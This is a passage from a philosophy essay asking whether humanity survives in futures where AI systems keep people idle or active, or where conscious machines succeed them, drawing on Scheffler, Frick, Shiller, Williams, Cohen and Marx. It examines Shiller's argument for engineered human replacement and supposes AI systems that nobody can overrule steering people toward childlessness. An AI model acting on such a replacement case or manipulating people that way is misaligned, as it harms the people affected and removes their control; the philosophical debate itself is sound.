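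His worry applies to the idle people much more than to the active ones. The cellist has colleagues who rely on her and perhaps pupils too. Even the idle people have friends whom they can console or betray, so they are not merely patients. The governing owners could slide in the same direction without losing any formal power, if they stopped turning up to vote and let the machines carry on as before. A later vote could still reverse everything, but nobody would bother to hold one. (Whether they would in fact keep such power once nobody needs their labour is a separate matter.)

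### The missing premise

Suppose Sparrow and Danaher are both right. It follows that the kept people have lost something important, and perhaps that someone has wronged them. It does not follow that humanity is gone. Sparrow compares them to pets and slaves, and both of those are alive. We object to slavery because there are people there who suffer it. To conclude that humanity has not survived, the agency view needs a further premise, which on its collective version is:

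> Humanity survives, in the sense that matters, only while people together can direct their common affairs.

Without this premise, Sparrow's claim that domination is bad shows at most that this kind of dependence is bad. Adding the premise makes his claim unnecessary, because loss of control would then be enough to show that humanity had not survived.

Krook comes close to a version of the premise about individuals. He imagines an AI that acts in people's best interests and takes over their decisions because it makes better ones. He calls the resulting loss of autonomy an existential risk because it would turn humans into "something lesser, more akin to a slave", and he assumes that no reward could make up for it. He notes that slave owners in the American South claimed their slaves were happy, and answers them with Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when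 they are most unhappy. But if the slaves were miserable, a welfarist can condemn slavery for that reason alone. To support the agency view, the example would need a slave who really is happy and has still lost something essential. Even that slave would still exist and still be fully human, as Douglass was before his escape.

Krook also compares dependence to conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian the power to make an adult's decisions. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. She kept touring while her father controlled her money and daily schedule, and in 2021 she told the judge that she wanted her life back. Her case shows how bad it can be when somebody else decides everything for you, supposedly for your own good. But she survived those thirteen years, and people can survive a loss that nothing could make up for. Losing the capacity to reason, as people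 do in Finneron-Burns's thought experiment about a virus, may be different, but the kept people can still reason.

### Infants, disabled people and subject peoples

Self-direction is a terrible test to apply to individuals, because newborns direct nothing and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. In *Love's Labor* (1999), the philosopher Eva Kittay writes about one such person, her daughter Sesha, who is affectionate, loves music, and has needed help with almost everything all her life. Kittay argues that political philosophers are wrong to picture society as an association of independent equals. Everyone has depended completely on someone else, and most people will again.

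Kittay also denies that unequal power always amounts to domination. For her, a carer dominates someone when she uses her power against that person's interests and for no legitimate purpose. Kind AI systems in the kept worlds would not dominate anybody on this definition, but they would on Pettit's, so part of Sparrow's case depends on which definition we adopt. Pettit's seems more useful for judging the situation of people who could govern themselves but are prevented from doing so. It is much less helpful with Sesha, who needs someone to have power over her life and to use it well.

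Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), complains that moral philosophers write about disabled people as "them", although all of us move along a scale of disability in childhood, illness and old age. People learn to reason for themselves only because others first cared for them without weighing the sacrifice. So dependence can't be the opposite of agency, since nobody would have agency without it. But the dependence MacIntyre defends belongs to networks of giving and receiving, in which those who received care as children later give it, often to different people. People kept by machines can still do this among themselves, though they give nothing back to the machines. MacIntyre gives good reasons not to despise dependence, but he was not defending a whole species' permanent, one-way dependence.

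Subject peoples are a harder case for the agency view because they lack collective control. Poland had no independent state between 1795 and 1918, while Russia, Prussia and Austria ruled most of its people. The Poles had little or no say over their common affairs, yet they remained a people, with their own language and a large body of poetry. If a people can survive like this for 123 years, it is hard to see why humanity could not.

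An agency theorist might reply that the rulers in such cases were at least human. But if human rule is enough, humanity would survive under a single tyrant with an army of obedient machines, but not if billions of people lived well under kind AI systems. If human rule isn't enough, then humanity hardly counted as surviving before ordinary people could vote.

A better reply is that subjects can rebel, and the Poles did eventually regain their country, whereas the kept people have no prospect of regaining control. The premise could then be that humanity survives only while people could still regain control if they lost it. This version is more plausible. It accounts for subject peoples and for most infants, who will one day direct their own lives, but not for Sesha.

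### A test for the species

In Sesha's case, the agency theorist can say that a test for the species doesn't have to apply to each member. A violinist with a broken wrist is still a member of her orchestra, even though an orchestra whose players could never play together again would no longer be an orchestra. In the same way, infants and severely disabled people can be full members of a humanity that directs itself. Some of them also have a say through others who know what they want, as the unconscious patient does through her doctors. So the agency view doesn't imply that anyone is less human for being unable to govern.

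This reply removes an objection to the premise but gives no reason to believe the premise. People form orchestras to play music, so it is fairly clear what would end one. Nobody set humanity up for a purpose, and other groups do survive the loss of self-direction. A family is still a family after a court puts it under the supervision of social workers. The agency theorist has to explain why humanity is more like an orchestra than a family. She might say that self-direction is the most valuable thing about us, but this would only show that losing it would be terrible, not that humanity would end.

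Suppose that after three hundred years the AI systems unexpectedly handed control back to the kept but active people. Most of us would say that people had been there all along and were now free, and it would be odd to say that humanity had come back into existence. An agency theorist could reply that the Polish state ended in 1795 and a new one began in 1918, although there were Poles throughout. If "humanity" names something like a state, it too could end and begin again while everybody lived on. But humanity has never had a common government. The control it would lose is spread among some two hundred states and a vast number of firms, families and clubs, and it is hard to say which of these, if any, would be the humanity that had ended.

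## The project view: a shared human endeavour must go on

So many different bodies control human affairs that it is hard to name what would end if people lost control. On the project view, another candidate is the work that each generation takes over from the last and leaves unfinished for the next. That work could end even if everybody lived on.

Astronomy is one example. Edmond Halley worked out that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. He died in 1742. On Christmas Day 1758, Johann Georg Palitzsch, a farmer and self-taught astronomer near Dresden, found it. The pursuit of justice can take just as long. In 1848 a hundred people at Seneca Falls, New York, signed a declaration of women's rights, including the right to vote. Only one of them, Charlotte Woodward, was still alive when a constitutional amendment secured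 that right in 1920.

A language is a less obvious case of a shared endeavour. Nobody set out to build English and it has no goal, but children learn it from older speakers, change it a little and pass it on. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, defines traditions as practices whose organising purpose is to preserve what people value so that it outlasts any one person or generation. Astronomy and the campaign for votes fit that definition fairly well. English fits it badly, because most people who speak it just want to be understood. Cornish fits better, because it died out and the people who revived it wanted it to last.

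### Frick's argument from final value

Frick starts from the claim that humanity has final value, partly because people can reason, respond to moral considerations, make art and have a sense of their own history. Valuing something in this way doesn't always mean wanting more of it. A person who values friendship needn't want as many friends as possible, and a person who thinks that tigers have final value wants tigers to go on existing, but needn't want as many as possible. Frick thinks that humanity calls for the same kind of response, which would give us a reason to make sure that there are future people, but no reason to make sure that there are as many as possible.

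On Frick's account, the unanimous decision of Bramble's generation to be the last can be bad even if it harms no one, because it lets something valuable come to an end. Mogensen groups Frick with G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something slightly better.

But to conserve humanity we need to know what it is. In Frick's case of the forgetful generations, each of which vanishes before the next is born, the species and its capacities survive but something still seems to be lost, which suggests that humanity is more than those two things. Most of the loss seems to remain even if machines bring the babies up kindly and everyone is as happy as we are, so it doesn't seem to come just from picturing neglected babies, as a welfarist might suspect. Finneron-Burns says that humanity, on this way of thinking,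 "almost seems like some corporate entity", independent of the people who make it up.

Frick does not say what the survival of humanity consists in. His case suggests that each generation must pass something on to the next, but this might be as little as a language and a few family stories. The idle dependents have that much, because they know their parents and perhaps their grandparents. They are far less cut off from the past than the generations in Frick's case, so the case does not show that humanity has ended among them.

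### Scheffler's childless world

Scheffler's main example comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone already alive can live out a normal lifespan, but nobody will be born after them. Scheffler conjectures that people in this world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, stop seeing reasons to pursue them and feel little attachment to them.

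Scheffler describes several kinds of activity that would suffer. Cancer research would lose its point because most of its benefits lie in the future. Writers and composers would lose the later audiences they had half in mind. People who keep up a tradition, or work for the survival of their nation, would know they were going to fail. James goes further, imagining people losing interest even in sex, while a government wins support by promising "freedom from fear, freedom from want, freedom from boredom". Scheffler finds this suggestive but doesn't rely on it.

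One objection is that people may only be afraid of growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler answers by imagining that the last generation has carefully programmed robot carers. He thinks the end of humanity would still seem catastrophic to them, even if they knew it would not shorten any living person's life or make it less comfortable. So he had already considered a comfortable population cared for by machines, although he is troubled there by the fact that nobody will come after it.

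Scheffler admits that all of this is conjecture. Mark Johnston, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, complains that Scheffler always attributes his own reactions to "us". Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, argues that people who care only about experiences could find the prospect just as distressing, because they would sympathize with the grieving last generation. That may be right about the distress, and a welfarist can also explain why the cancer researcher would lose heart, since she would have hardly any future patients to help. A welfarist would find it harder to explain why, in another of Scheffler's examples, a historian gives up a planned study of Bulgarian military history, since that study was never going to make many people happier.

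Even if people did lose heart, they might be making a mistake. Scheffler separates the claim that our attitudes depend on a human future from the claim that the value of what we do depends on it. To connect them, he imagines an all-powerful being who offers either to give humanity a future again or to give us a drug that makes us falsely believe it has one. Either would restore our enthusiasm, but we wouldn't think them equally good. This suggests we think the future itself matters, not only our confidence in it, though it doesn't prove we are right. Scheffler is fairly sure we are right about cancer research and keeping up traditions, and much less sure about intellectual work.

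### Would idle successors do?

If people live on as dependents who produce nothing, there will still be generations after us. Whether they could play the part that Scheffler gives to future people depends on what we need them for.

The dependents would do very well as beneficiaries. If we cured cancer, they would be free of it for as long as they existed. They would also make a decent audience, with all day to read novels and listen to quartets. But a violin maker who hopes that others will go on making violins would have no successors among them. The project of the Seneca Falls signatories would fare worst, because nobody in that world would have a vote that counts.

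Johnston puts the general question in terms of what Scheffler calls value-laden lives, in which people are wholeheartedly engaged with things they value. He imagines futures in which human beings are pacified food for hungry aliens, or do nothing except take part in reality shows. He thinks a future without value-laden lives would demoralise us much as extinction would, though he isn't sure Scheffler would agree. The idle people are better off than the people in those futures because they love their friends, and a woman who sits up all night with a dying friend is certainly engaged with something she values.

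Scheffler also lists things that would keep their importance in a childless world. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship probably would too. Games create what he calls "self-contained bubbles of significance". Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square matters only within the game, so humanity's coming extinction would not make it matter less. He adds that personal comfort and pleasure would probably suffer least from knowing that the world was going to end. The idle people's lives consist largely of the things on this list, so if he is right, they spend their time as a last generation might, although they still have children.

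Scheffler doubts that games would stay enjoyable in such conditions. Part of their appeal may be that they give us a rest from things that matter, and the players would have little to rest from. If the same is true of the idle people, they may be less content than is assumed in the case. But people also play games because they like the company or enjoy getting better at something, and neither reason depends on having a serious job to escape from.

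Scheffler's argument reaches only so far into the future. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a nine-year-old boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years off. Scheffler concludes that we don't need humanity to last for ever, only for a healthy and indefinitely long time after our deaths. An idle world that began ten thousand years from now would therefore hardly affect our reasons for acting today. His argument gives us a strong interest in the next few centuries but can't by itself justify a permanent guarantee. Frick's argument has no such limit, because the final value of humanity doesn't shrink with distance in time.

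### What has to persist

Another philosopher, Seana Shiffrin, responded to Scheffler by asking whether the things we value have to persist or only the practice of valuing. According to a reader's summary, *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she thinks extinction dismays us mainly because the practice would be lost. Some valuable things ought to end, and later generations may replace our values with others. We can accept this, but we mind when valuable things disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons". We don't mourn alchemy, for example, because chemists had excellent reasons to give it up.

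On this view, the reason people in the idle world stopped doing science matters a great deal. They had a good reason if they had asked every question they cared about and understood the answers, but a poor reason or none if they gradually lost the habit because asking a machine was easier. Either way they still practise valuing, since they care about their friends and act on reasons. Shiffrin's version of the view is therefore more favourable to them than one that requires particular sciences and arts to continue.

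In his reply to her, Scheffler seems, on Cholbi's reading, to retreat from the claim that the wish to preserve what we value is fundamental to our dismay. In the lectures themselves, he hopes that future people will share our most important values, but he also thinks it matters that human beings survive even if their values change in ways we would dislike. By that standard, idle successors would be a disappointment, but much better than no successors.

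Hans Jonas was more demanding. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he tells us to act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with the permanence of "genuine human life". He thought the idea of happiness was too uncertain to be the test of a future. He argued that we should protect people's capacity to meet their duty to be truly human, and he worried that technology meant to bring about a utopia might take this capacity away. The idle people seem to be what he feared, although his model of responsibility is a parent's care for a newborn child, which idle parents could still provide if the machines left it to them. His demand also concerns what people are capable of more than what they hand on. A generation could be fully responsible and still start nothing that outlasted it, so his argument supports the agency view at least as much as the project view.

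Edmund Burke's picture of society fits the project view more closely. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he calls society a partnership in science, art and virtue. He says it joins the living with the dead and the unborn because its ends take many generations to reach. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, applies this idea to humanity as a whole in *The Precipice* (2020). We can do nothing in return for the people who gave us medicine and the alphabet, so he suggests that we meet our obligation to them by helping the generations after us.

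The idle people have inherited as much as anyone and pass on very little of it. It is less clear whether they wrong anybody, because they never agreed to the partnership and the dead can't benefit from it. Their children may not feel deprived either, since the machines give them everything they ask for. About the only thing their parents could give them that the machines could not is a place in something their family or people had been doing for a long time.

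### Is there one project to continue?

Burke's partners never met, and most of them never agreed to anything. Philosophers who study joint action usually require more. On Michael Bratman's account, two people paint a house together if each intends that they paint it, each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, their plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. They needn't agree about everything, but they can't each insist on a different colour for the same door. In Margaret Gilbert's example of two people going for a walk together, the walkers are jointly committed, so neither can call the walk off alone, and if one strides ahead, the other is entitled to complain.

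Humanity meets neither standard. Most people have never intended anything on behalf of the species. Halley couldn't fit his plans together with those of a farmer he had never heard of, and nobody is jointly committed with people who don't yet exist. Simone de Beauvoir also thought that people's goals conflict too much for anyone to serve humanity as such, remarking that "one will always work for certain men against others" (quoted in Altshuler 2020, *The Significance of Future Generations*). If a shared human endeavour requires a joint intention, there has never been one, so it can't end.

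Beauvoir also suggests a way out. As Altshuler explains, she thinks that whatever we achieve is only a "point of departure" that other people can build on or ignore, and that we take up projects expecting others to carry them further. Halley, for example, left a prediction in the hope that somebody would check it, and Palitzsch, who knew about it, did. They had no joint intention, and Gilbert would probably deny that they acted together, but they plainly both contributed to one piece of work. The project view needs only links like these, so it doesn't have to claim that humanity acts as a group.

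The drawback is that we now have many chains of work instead of a single project. People have worked on astronomy for thousands of years and on aircraft for little more than a century. Thousands of languages have died, yet humanity has survived, so its survival can't depend on any particular chain. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that a thread is strong because many fibres overlap, even if none of them runs its whole length, and a defender of the project view could say the same of humanity. The view then wouldn't specify exactly how many fibres can break before humanity ends. This vagueness doesn't make the view false, and it matters less in the idle world, where nearly all the fibres have broken.

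### Science, beer and weekend baseball

Many people will suspect that the project view is elitist. If humanity survives through its science and music, the billions who ploughed fields and brought up children would seem to have taken no part in the project. Even if the view implies nothing about the worth of individuals, it might lead the drafters of a guarantee to protect observatories and conservatoires before anything that most people care about.

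Altshuler's examples support the opposite view. He argues that people value brewing beer, collecting stamps, Cajun cooking, helping at the local library and playing baseball at weekends partly because they expect these practices to go on after them. Someone may take up brewing for the taste and the fun of experimenting. If she sticks with it, she will probably join a club, teach beginners and start to care whether anyone will still brew in fifty years. Palitzsch was a farmer, and people who never published anything taught most children to talk, cook and tell right from wrong.

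This is a good answer, but it makes the requirement much easier to meet. If weekend baseball counts as part of the human endeavour, it is hard to see why the idle people's card games don't, since the rules are old and someone must have taught them. The view is elitist if it counts only a narrow list of projects, but with a broad list almost any human life will satisfy it, and it will condemn hardly any future.

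The best test of whether the shared endeavour goes on seems to be whether people act as custodians, Scheffler's word for those who look after values that will one day belong to others. A group of friends may play cards every evening and not care whether anyone plays after they are dead. Another group may teach the game to their grandchildren, argue over the rules and write down the best hands. Only the second group is carrying something on, and joining it takes no special talent. If Altshuler is right about hobbies, a population with unlimited leisure would gradually take up the second kind of card playing without being told to. The kept and idle world may then be quite hard to bring about, unless the machines somehow discouraged people from forming such attachments.

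### The two kept worlds

The kept but active people pass the project view's test, although they fail the agency view's. Their orchestras train young players, their scientists build on their teachers' work, and parents pass on a faith or a way of cooking.

Even here, the old endeavour of settling who governs and on what terms has stopped, because these people can argue about justice as much as they like but can't change the arrangements they live under. Their science may also be less serious than it looks. If the machines have already determined how a certain protein folds, a biologist who spends twenty years finding out risks spending them on what is only a game.

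Whether that is fair to her depends on what science is for. If the aim is only that the answer exists somewhere, the machines have achieved it. But if the aim is for people to understand nature, each generation still has to learn the subject, and some of its members have to find ways to make it understandable. In that case, she and her pupils are doing real work.

People who are kept and idle barely satisfy the project view, if they satisfy it at all. They have inherited a language and will pass it on, but they don't care whether it lasts. If the machines began talking to the children in a new language, the parents would presumably learn it too. The machines may be carrying on the research, but that doesn't make it something people do. The libraries are still there, however, and a curious teenager could pick up astronomy where people had left it, as others did when they revived Cornish. It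 is hard to say whether such a long gap counts as an end, and the same question arises in the history of peoples such as the Crow nation.

Producing goods does not distinguish the two worlds, since the economy needs nothing from either population. Someone who carries on a project does produce something in a loose sense, such as a proof, a recording or a well-taught pupil, but nobody has to buy it or depend on it for a living. Palitzsch's comet, for example, fed no one. Frick's vanishing generations could grow their own food and build their own houses and still fail the test, because each generation would leave nothing that the next could knowingly take up.

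## Do the three views require that the survivors be human?

All three views use the word "people", which is naturally read as "human beings", but none of them gives a reason to read it that way. Frick's vanishing generations are all human and fail the project view's test, while the machine successors seem to pass it. A guarantee against replacement is supposed to rule out a future of machine successors, so its drafters need a reason why humans in particular should remain.

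### Machine successors on each view

A welfarist values a future of machines only if they are conscious, because otherwise it contains no well-being and is worth no more than an empty universe. Conscious machines could be happier than we are and could probably live on less. In the earlier calculation, the best achievable total of well-being is $R/(e\,r_0)$, where $R$ is what the machines produce and $r_0$ is the share at which a life is only just worth living. If a conscious machine needed a thousandth of a human's share, the best total would be a thousand times higher. A welfarist can still say that humanity has died out if only conscious machines remain, but she has no reason to mind unless people suffered along the way.

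The successors also do well on the agency view. Nobody keeps them, and they can change course whenever they like. They might even direct their affairs more actively than the governing owners, who could stop turning up to vote. Sparrow's doubt about machines with fixed desires doesn't apply to them, since nothing in the case fixes theirs. The agency view sets only a necessary condition for survival, so its defenders can add that the survivors must also be human. But machines could have what these defenders admire about self-direction.

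Of the three views, the project view may most readily allow survivors who aren't human. An AI system with a telescope could have confirmed Halley's prediction as well as Palitzsch did, and a violin maker who found no successors among the idle people could train machine apprentices. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could give our lives more meaning. One of his reasons concerns what he calls the collective afterlife, the human-like lives that continue after we die.

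The machine successors carry on the science and music that the idle people have given up, and unlike the idle people, they have no keepers. The agency view and the project view, on their own, therefore have the awkward implication that humanity is doing better among the machines than among billions of living humans.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), thinks we should welcome machine successors. He assumes we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, so that they could be conscious, fall in love and write novels about self-doubt. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out our vices. Evolution shaped us to survive, whether or not we were happy, so we age, want things we can't have and are cruel to one another, but we wouldn't have to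 build those traits into our creations.

He then needs a moral principle, which he calls Future Beneficence, that we should make a modest sacrifice when it would make later generations far better off, even if it changes who those future beings are. He supports it with the mirror-image principle, which most people accept, that we should not make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Few of us would excuse a polluter on the grounds that his victims would never have been born if he had behaved differently.

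Shiller argues that we must accept both principles or reject both. The view that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them gives no reason to accept only one, because a choice that determines who will exist makes no particular future person better or worse off. We can only compare the level of well-being in one future with the level in another, so a reason to avoid the lower level is equally a reason to choose the higher. Besides, almost every policy with distant effects does some harm, so if benefits could never make up for harms, we could hardly adopt any policy.

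His last premise is that human lives fall well short of the best possible and use up land, energy and raw materials that could support artificial creatures with much better lives. He concludes that once we can design such creatures, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them.

He imagines this happening without force. Each generation might be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. He also accepts that readers who find the conclusion unacceptable may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

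Shiller answers several objections. If imperfection gives life depth, we could build the right amount into our successors, and that is unlikely to be the amount we have. Even if medicine could perfect human beings, creating new beings from scratch would probably be easier, and they would need less food and space. If variety is valuable, designers could produce more of it than nature has, and we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. This last suggestion should worry anyone drafting a guarantee that humans will continue to exist, since a few villages would satisfy it.

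The argument also applies most strongly to dependents who produce nothing. Unlike a working population, people in the kept worlds don't help make the resources they use, and the energy that heats their houses could instead run happier minds.

Its weakest point is probably that we might not know whether the machines were really happy. If we replaced ourselves with systems that only behaved as if they were, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Shiller calls such doubts very reasonable but says they don't affect the moral question, and he is right. They are a reason to wait, perhaps for a very long time, but they could not support a permanent guarantee if we ever resolved them. His claim that replacement would require little sacrifice from us is also doubtful. If Scheffler is right about how much of what we do depends on there being people after us, we could lose a great deal by giving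 up human successors, unless we came to think of machines as our successors.

### Who counts as "us"?

Some definitions of humanity would include the machine successors, so their future would not count as humanity's end. Finneron-Burns, whose own definition requires human bodies, quotes two of these. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined humanity in 2013 as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Ord says that his use of "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

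Finneron-Burns also gives Bostrom's and Ord's reasons. Bostrom thinks that the biological concept of a species need not match what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that might not be a catastrophe and could even be very desirable. Ord says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons.

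Bostrom's and Ord's definitions would include different machines. An intelligent system whose only goal was to make steel would be part of humanity on Bostrom's definition because it came from Earth, though he would presumably still consider it a catastrophe if such a system took over. It would not meet Ord's definition because it isn't a moral agent. The machine successors carry on moral inquiry, so they meet Bostrom's definition and may well meet Ord's. Two governments could therefore sign the same treaty promising "the survival of humanity" even if one of them would be content for human beings to die out.

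In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks whether some AI systems could be "some of us" and looks for an answer in theories of what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a living human organism, so no AI system without a biological body could be one of us. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and your mind went with it, you would go too, which suggests that you and your organism are different things.

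On the psychological approach, whether an AI system could be one of us depends on what a mind can be made of. If consciousness requires living tissue, ordinary computers could not qualify. But some AI systems might if functionalists are right that having a mind depends on how a system's states work together, whatever the system is made of.

Sauchelli thinks people who worry about extinction by AI will have difficulty defining "us" in a way that includes our evolved descendants but excludes dangerous machines. They might include every organism suitably related to *Homo sapiens*. But if the environment deteriorated until people could survive only by replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial material, humanity would be extinct by this definition, even if the process worked and these people later decided to return to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that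 many who study existential risk would disagree.

He doubts that AI systems, at least of the present kind, can be some of us, because he isn't convinced that our kind of consciousness is possible in digital form. Even if it is possible, having minds like ours wouldn't be enough to make AI systems members of our group. A Martian poet might think and feel much as we do, but if we all died and she lived, nobody would say that humanity had survived. Something would have to connect her to us, such as descent or a shared history. AI systems that learned from human writing have more of a connection to us than the Martian does, but whether it is enough depends on why belonging matters. Finneron-Burns appeals to the kinship we feel with our own kind, and Sauchelli replies that she has not shown why that kinship should guide our choices.

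### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The appeal to kinship comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006). Williams argues that human beings matter more to us. He doesn't claim that they matter more from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view. Critics such as Peter Singer call this preference speciesism and compare it to racism.

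Williams answers that racists and sexists, when challenged, had to find further reasons, usually false ones about intelligence or character, because "he's white" was no reason by itself. But "it's a human being" does seem to work as a reason. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like. A critic who would rather go by self-awareness or rationality has to explain why those qualities matter. If he says the world is simply better for containing them, he is again relying on the universe's point of view.

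Williams then imagines the arrival of benevolent aliens who have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence makes societies unstable, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". If these wise and fair-minded aliens then concluded that this part of the universe would never improve until we were gone, people who had collaborated on principle could not be sure that their reluctance to go was more than another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?" Shiller takes the opposite side from Williams, asking us to set aside our bias towards our own species and have "the grace to step out of the way".

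Williams makes a good case that loyalty to our species is intelligible and differs from racism. It is less clear that this loyalty should prevail. He admits that group loyalties often come with lies and violence, and someone could feel loyal to our species and still think that an enormous gain in happiness mattered more. This loyalty also gives only humans a reason to prefer humans. AI systems that were loyal to their own kind would have the same sort of reason to prefer themselves. So if a guarantee depends on AI systems to keep it, we can't expect this argument to persuade them, although their makers could try to design them to act on our loyalty and have none of their own.

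The example of the burning building suggests that the loyalty extends to dependents. The rescuers don't ask whether the people inside have jobs or long-term plans, and Williams objects to replacing "human being" with tests applied to each individual. The story about the aliens is less reassuring, because the resisters are also defending their culture and independence, and the dependents have little left of either. If the loyalty is to a way of life, the dependents may have lost much of their claim to it. But Williams describes it as loyalty to one's species, and on that reading they have as strong a claim as any other human.

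### Cohen on keeping what we have

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. We can value a valuable thing as that particular thing, and not only for the amount of value it has. We can also value it because of its special relation to us. Parents who could exchange their daughter for a cleverer and happier child would refuse, and few of us would think they had made a mistake.

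Cohen's bias directly challenges Shiller, who compares the value of human lives with the value of artificial ones and chooses the greater. But people die, and everyone alive in five hundred years will have replaced someone, so the bias has to protect humanity as something that continues while its members change. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees grow up as the old ones die. Shiller's painless replacement would be like letting each oak in a wood live out its natural life but planting something finer in the gaps, until the oak wood was gone.

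It is uncertain how strong the bias is. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, calls it "non-absolute", so a large enough gain might outweigh it, and the gain Shiller describes is a perpetual utopia. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Humanity's long past would then add to its value, but enough happy machines could still be worth more.

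Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to preserve things on psychology. We become attached to valuable things that are part of our lives, and severing the attachment hurts, so we have a reason to favour a thing that someone is attached to over one that nobody is attached to. This is easier to accept than a basic bias towards whatever exists. But it would leave humanity badly protected in the kept worlds, where AI systems might bring up children who didn't care whether any more humans came after them.

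Humanity might also be replaced without machine successors, if people altered themselves little by little until nothing we cherish was left. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) consider whether Cohen's bias raises a new challenge to human enhancement technologies. Drafters who relied on this bias would have to decide how much humanity could change and still be what they meant to keep.

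Cohen's claim protects dependents well because it applies to anything valuable, however useless and however far from the best of its kind. The idle people love their friends and enjoy their lives, so there is plenty to preserve. On Cohen's view, we should resist replacing them with machines merely because the machines would do more science. His bias towards existing value also gives us a reason not to become idle, since we would be letting valuable sciences and crafts lapse. But the bias doesn't favour humans as such. If a machine civilisation had flourished for ten thousand years, the bias would count against replacing it with people.

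### The claims of people already alive

A simpler reason not to replace existing people is that killing them or driving them out to make room for others would wrong them, however good the others' lives would be. The wrong doesn't depend on how they spend their days. A card player has as strong a claim as a cellist not to be killed to make room for a happier machine, and so does Kittay's daughter Sesha, who will never govern anything. Shiller himself rules out replacing people by force.

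By themselves, these claims would not prevent a gradual dying-out that everybody agreed to, because people who are never born have no claims. But each child who is born has the same claim as her parents, so a guarantee based on it would protect anyone alive in five hundred years. Many people also want to have children, and Shiller concedes that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle them to do so. His gentle extinction would therefore need nearly everyone's free agreement in every generation. In the kept worlds it would be very hard to tell whether people had agreed freely, because AI systems that nobody could overrule might make childlessness attractive, or argue for it better than any human could argue against it.

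Conscious machines that already existed would have claims too, and people would have no right to switch them off just to make room for more humans. So a guarantee can forbid replacing people without implying that they are better than machines.

Cohen's bias and the claims of the living apply to idle people as well as active ones. This is a reason to keep the requirement that the survivors be human separate from any requirement that they govern themselves or carry on a shared endeavour. Suppose a guarantee defined humanity as human beings who did both. People who drifted into idleness under kind machines would then fall outside the definition, and replacing them with more active successors would not violate the guarantee. With separate requirements, people who had lost their independence and let their sciences lapse would still be protected against replacement.

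## Does a good or active life require producing?

If people cannot live well without making or doing things that others need, then everyone in the imagined futures that contain humans would lack something essential, even the governing owners. But if work matters only because it brings money and company, people who got those some other way would be missing nothing. Philosophers have disagreed about this since antiquity, and researchers have studied people without work since the 1930s.

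### Marx on labour and need

Marx, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, calls productive life "the life of the species". Bees and beavers build too, he says, but only what they or their young immediately need. People choose what to make and care whether it is beautiful. In Marx's view, a worker under capitalism does this distinctively human activity merely to stay alive, so he feels free only when eating, drinking or procreating, which animals also do.

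On this view, the idle people have lost most of what made them human. But Marx was attacking labour that people do under compulsion, and he adds that man "only truly produces in freedom" from physical need. Suppose a woman in the world where people are supported but active spends a year building a cello because she wants to hear how it will sound. By this standard, she produces more truly than a mill hand did in 1844, even though the economy doesn't need her.

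Marx's notes on the economist James Mill make her case harder. In a passage quoted in Liberty Matters (2018), he imagines people producing "as human beings". Each would enjoy putting their own character into what they made, and would enjoy knowing, when someone else used it, that their work had met a human need. Kandiyali, in *The Importance of Others*, interprets Marx's ideal as realising oneself by providing others with what they need to realise themselves. If he is right, the cello maker needs a cellist to make cellos for, and the machines could have given that cellist an equally good cello.

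It isn't obvious that being replaceable spoils anything. If a baker gave up her shop today, someone else would soon sell bread to her customers, but she still feeds them now. She is replaceable without being useless, and people living among machines could meet one another's needs in the same way. Unlike people in Restrepo's economy, though, today's bakers can each say that somebody has to do the work, because people would notice if all the bakers stopped at once.

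Marx's later work is closer to the opposite tradition. *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published from Marx's drafts in 1894, places "the true realm of freedom" beyond material production. Marx held that producing what we need will always be a matter of necessity, and that the best people can do is control production in common and spend as little energy on it as possible. He wanted a shorter working day so that people would have time to develop their powers for their own sake. The governing owners come close to meeting this standard without working, while the dependents have the free time but no share in controlling production.

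### Aristotle and Keynes on leisure

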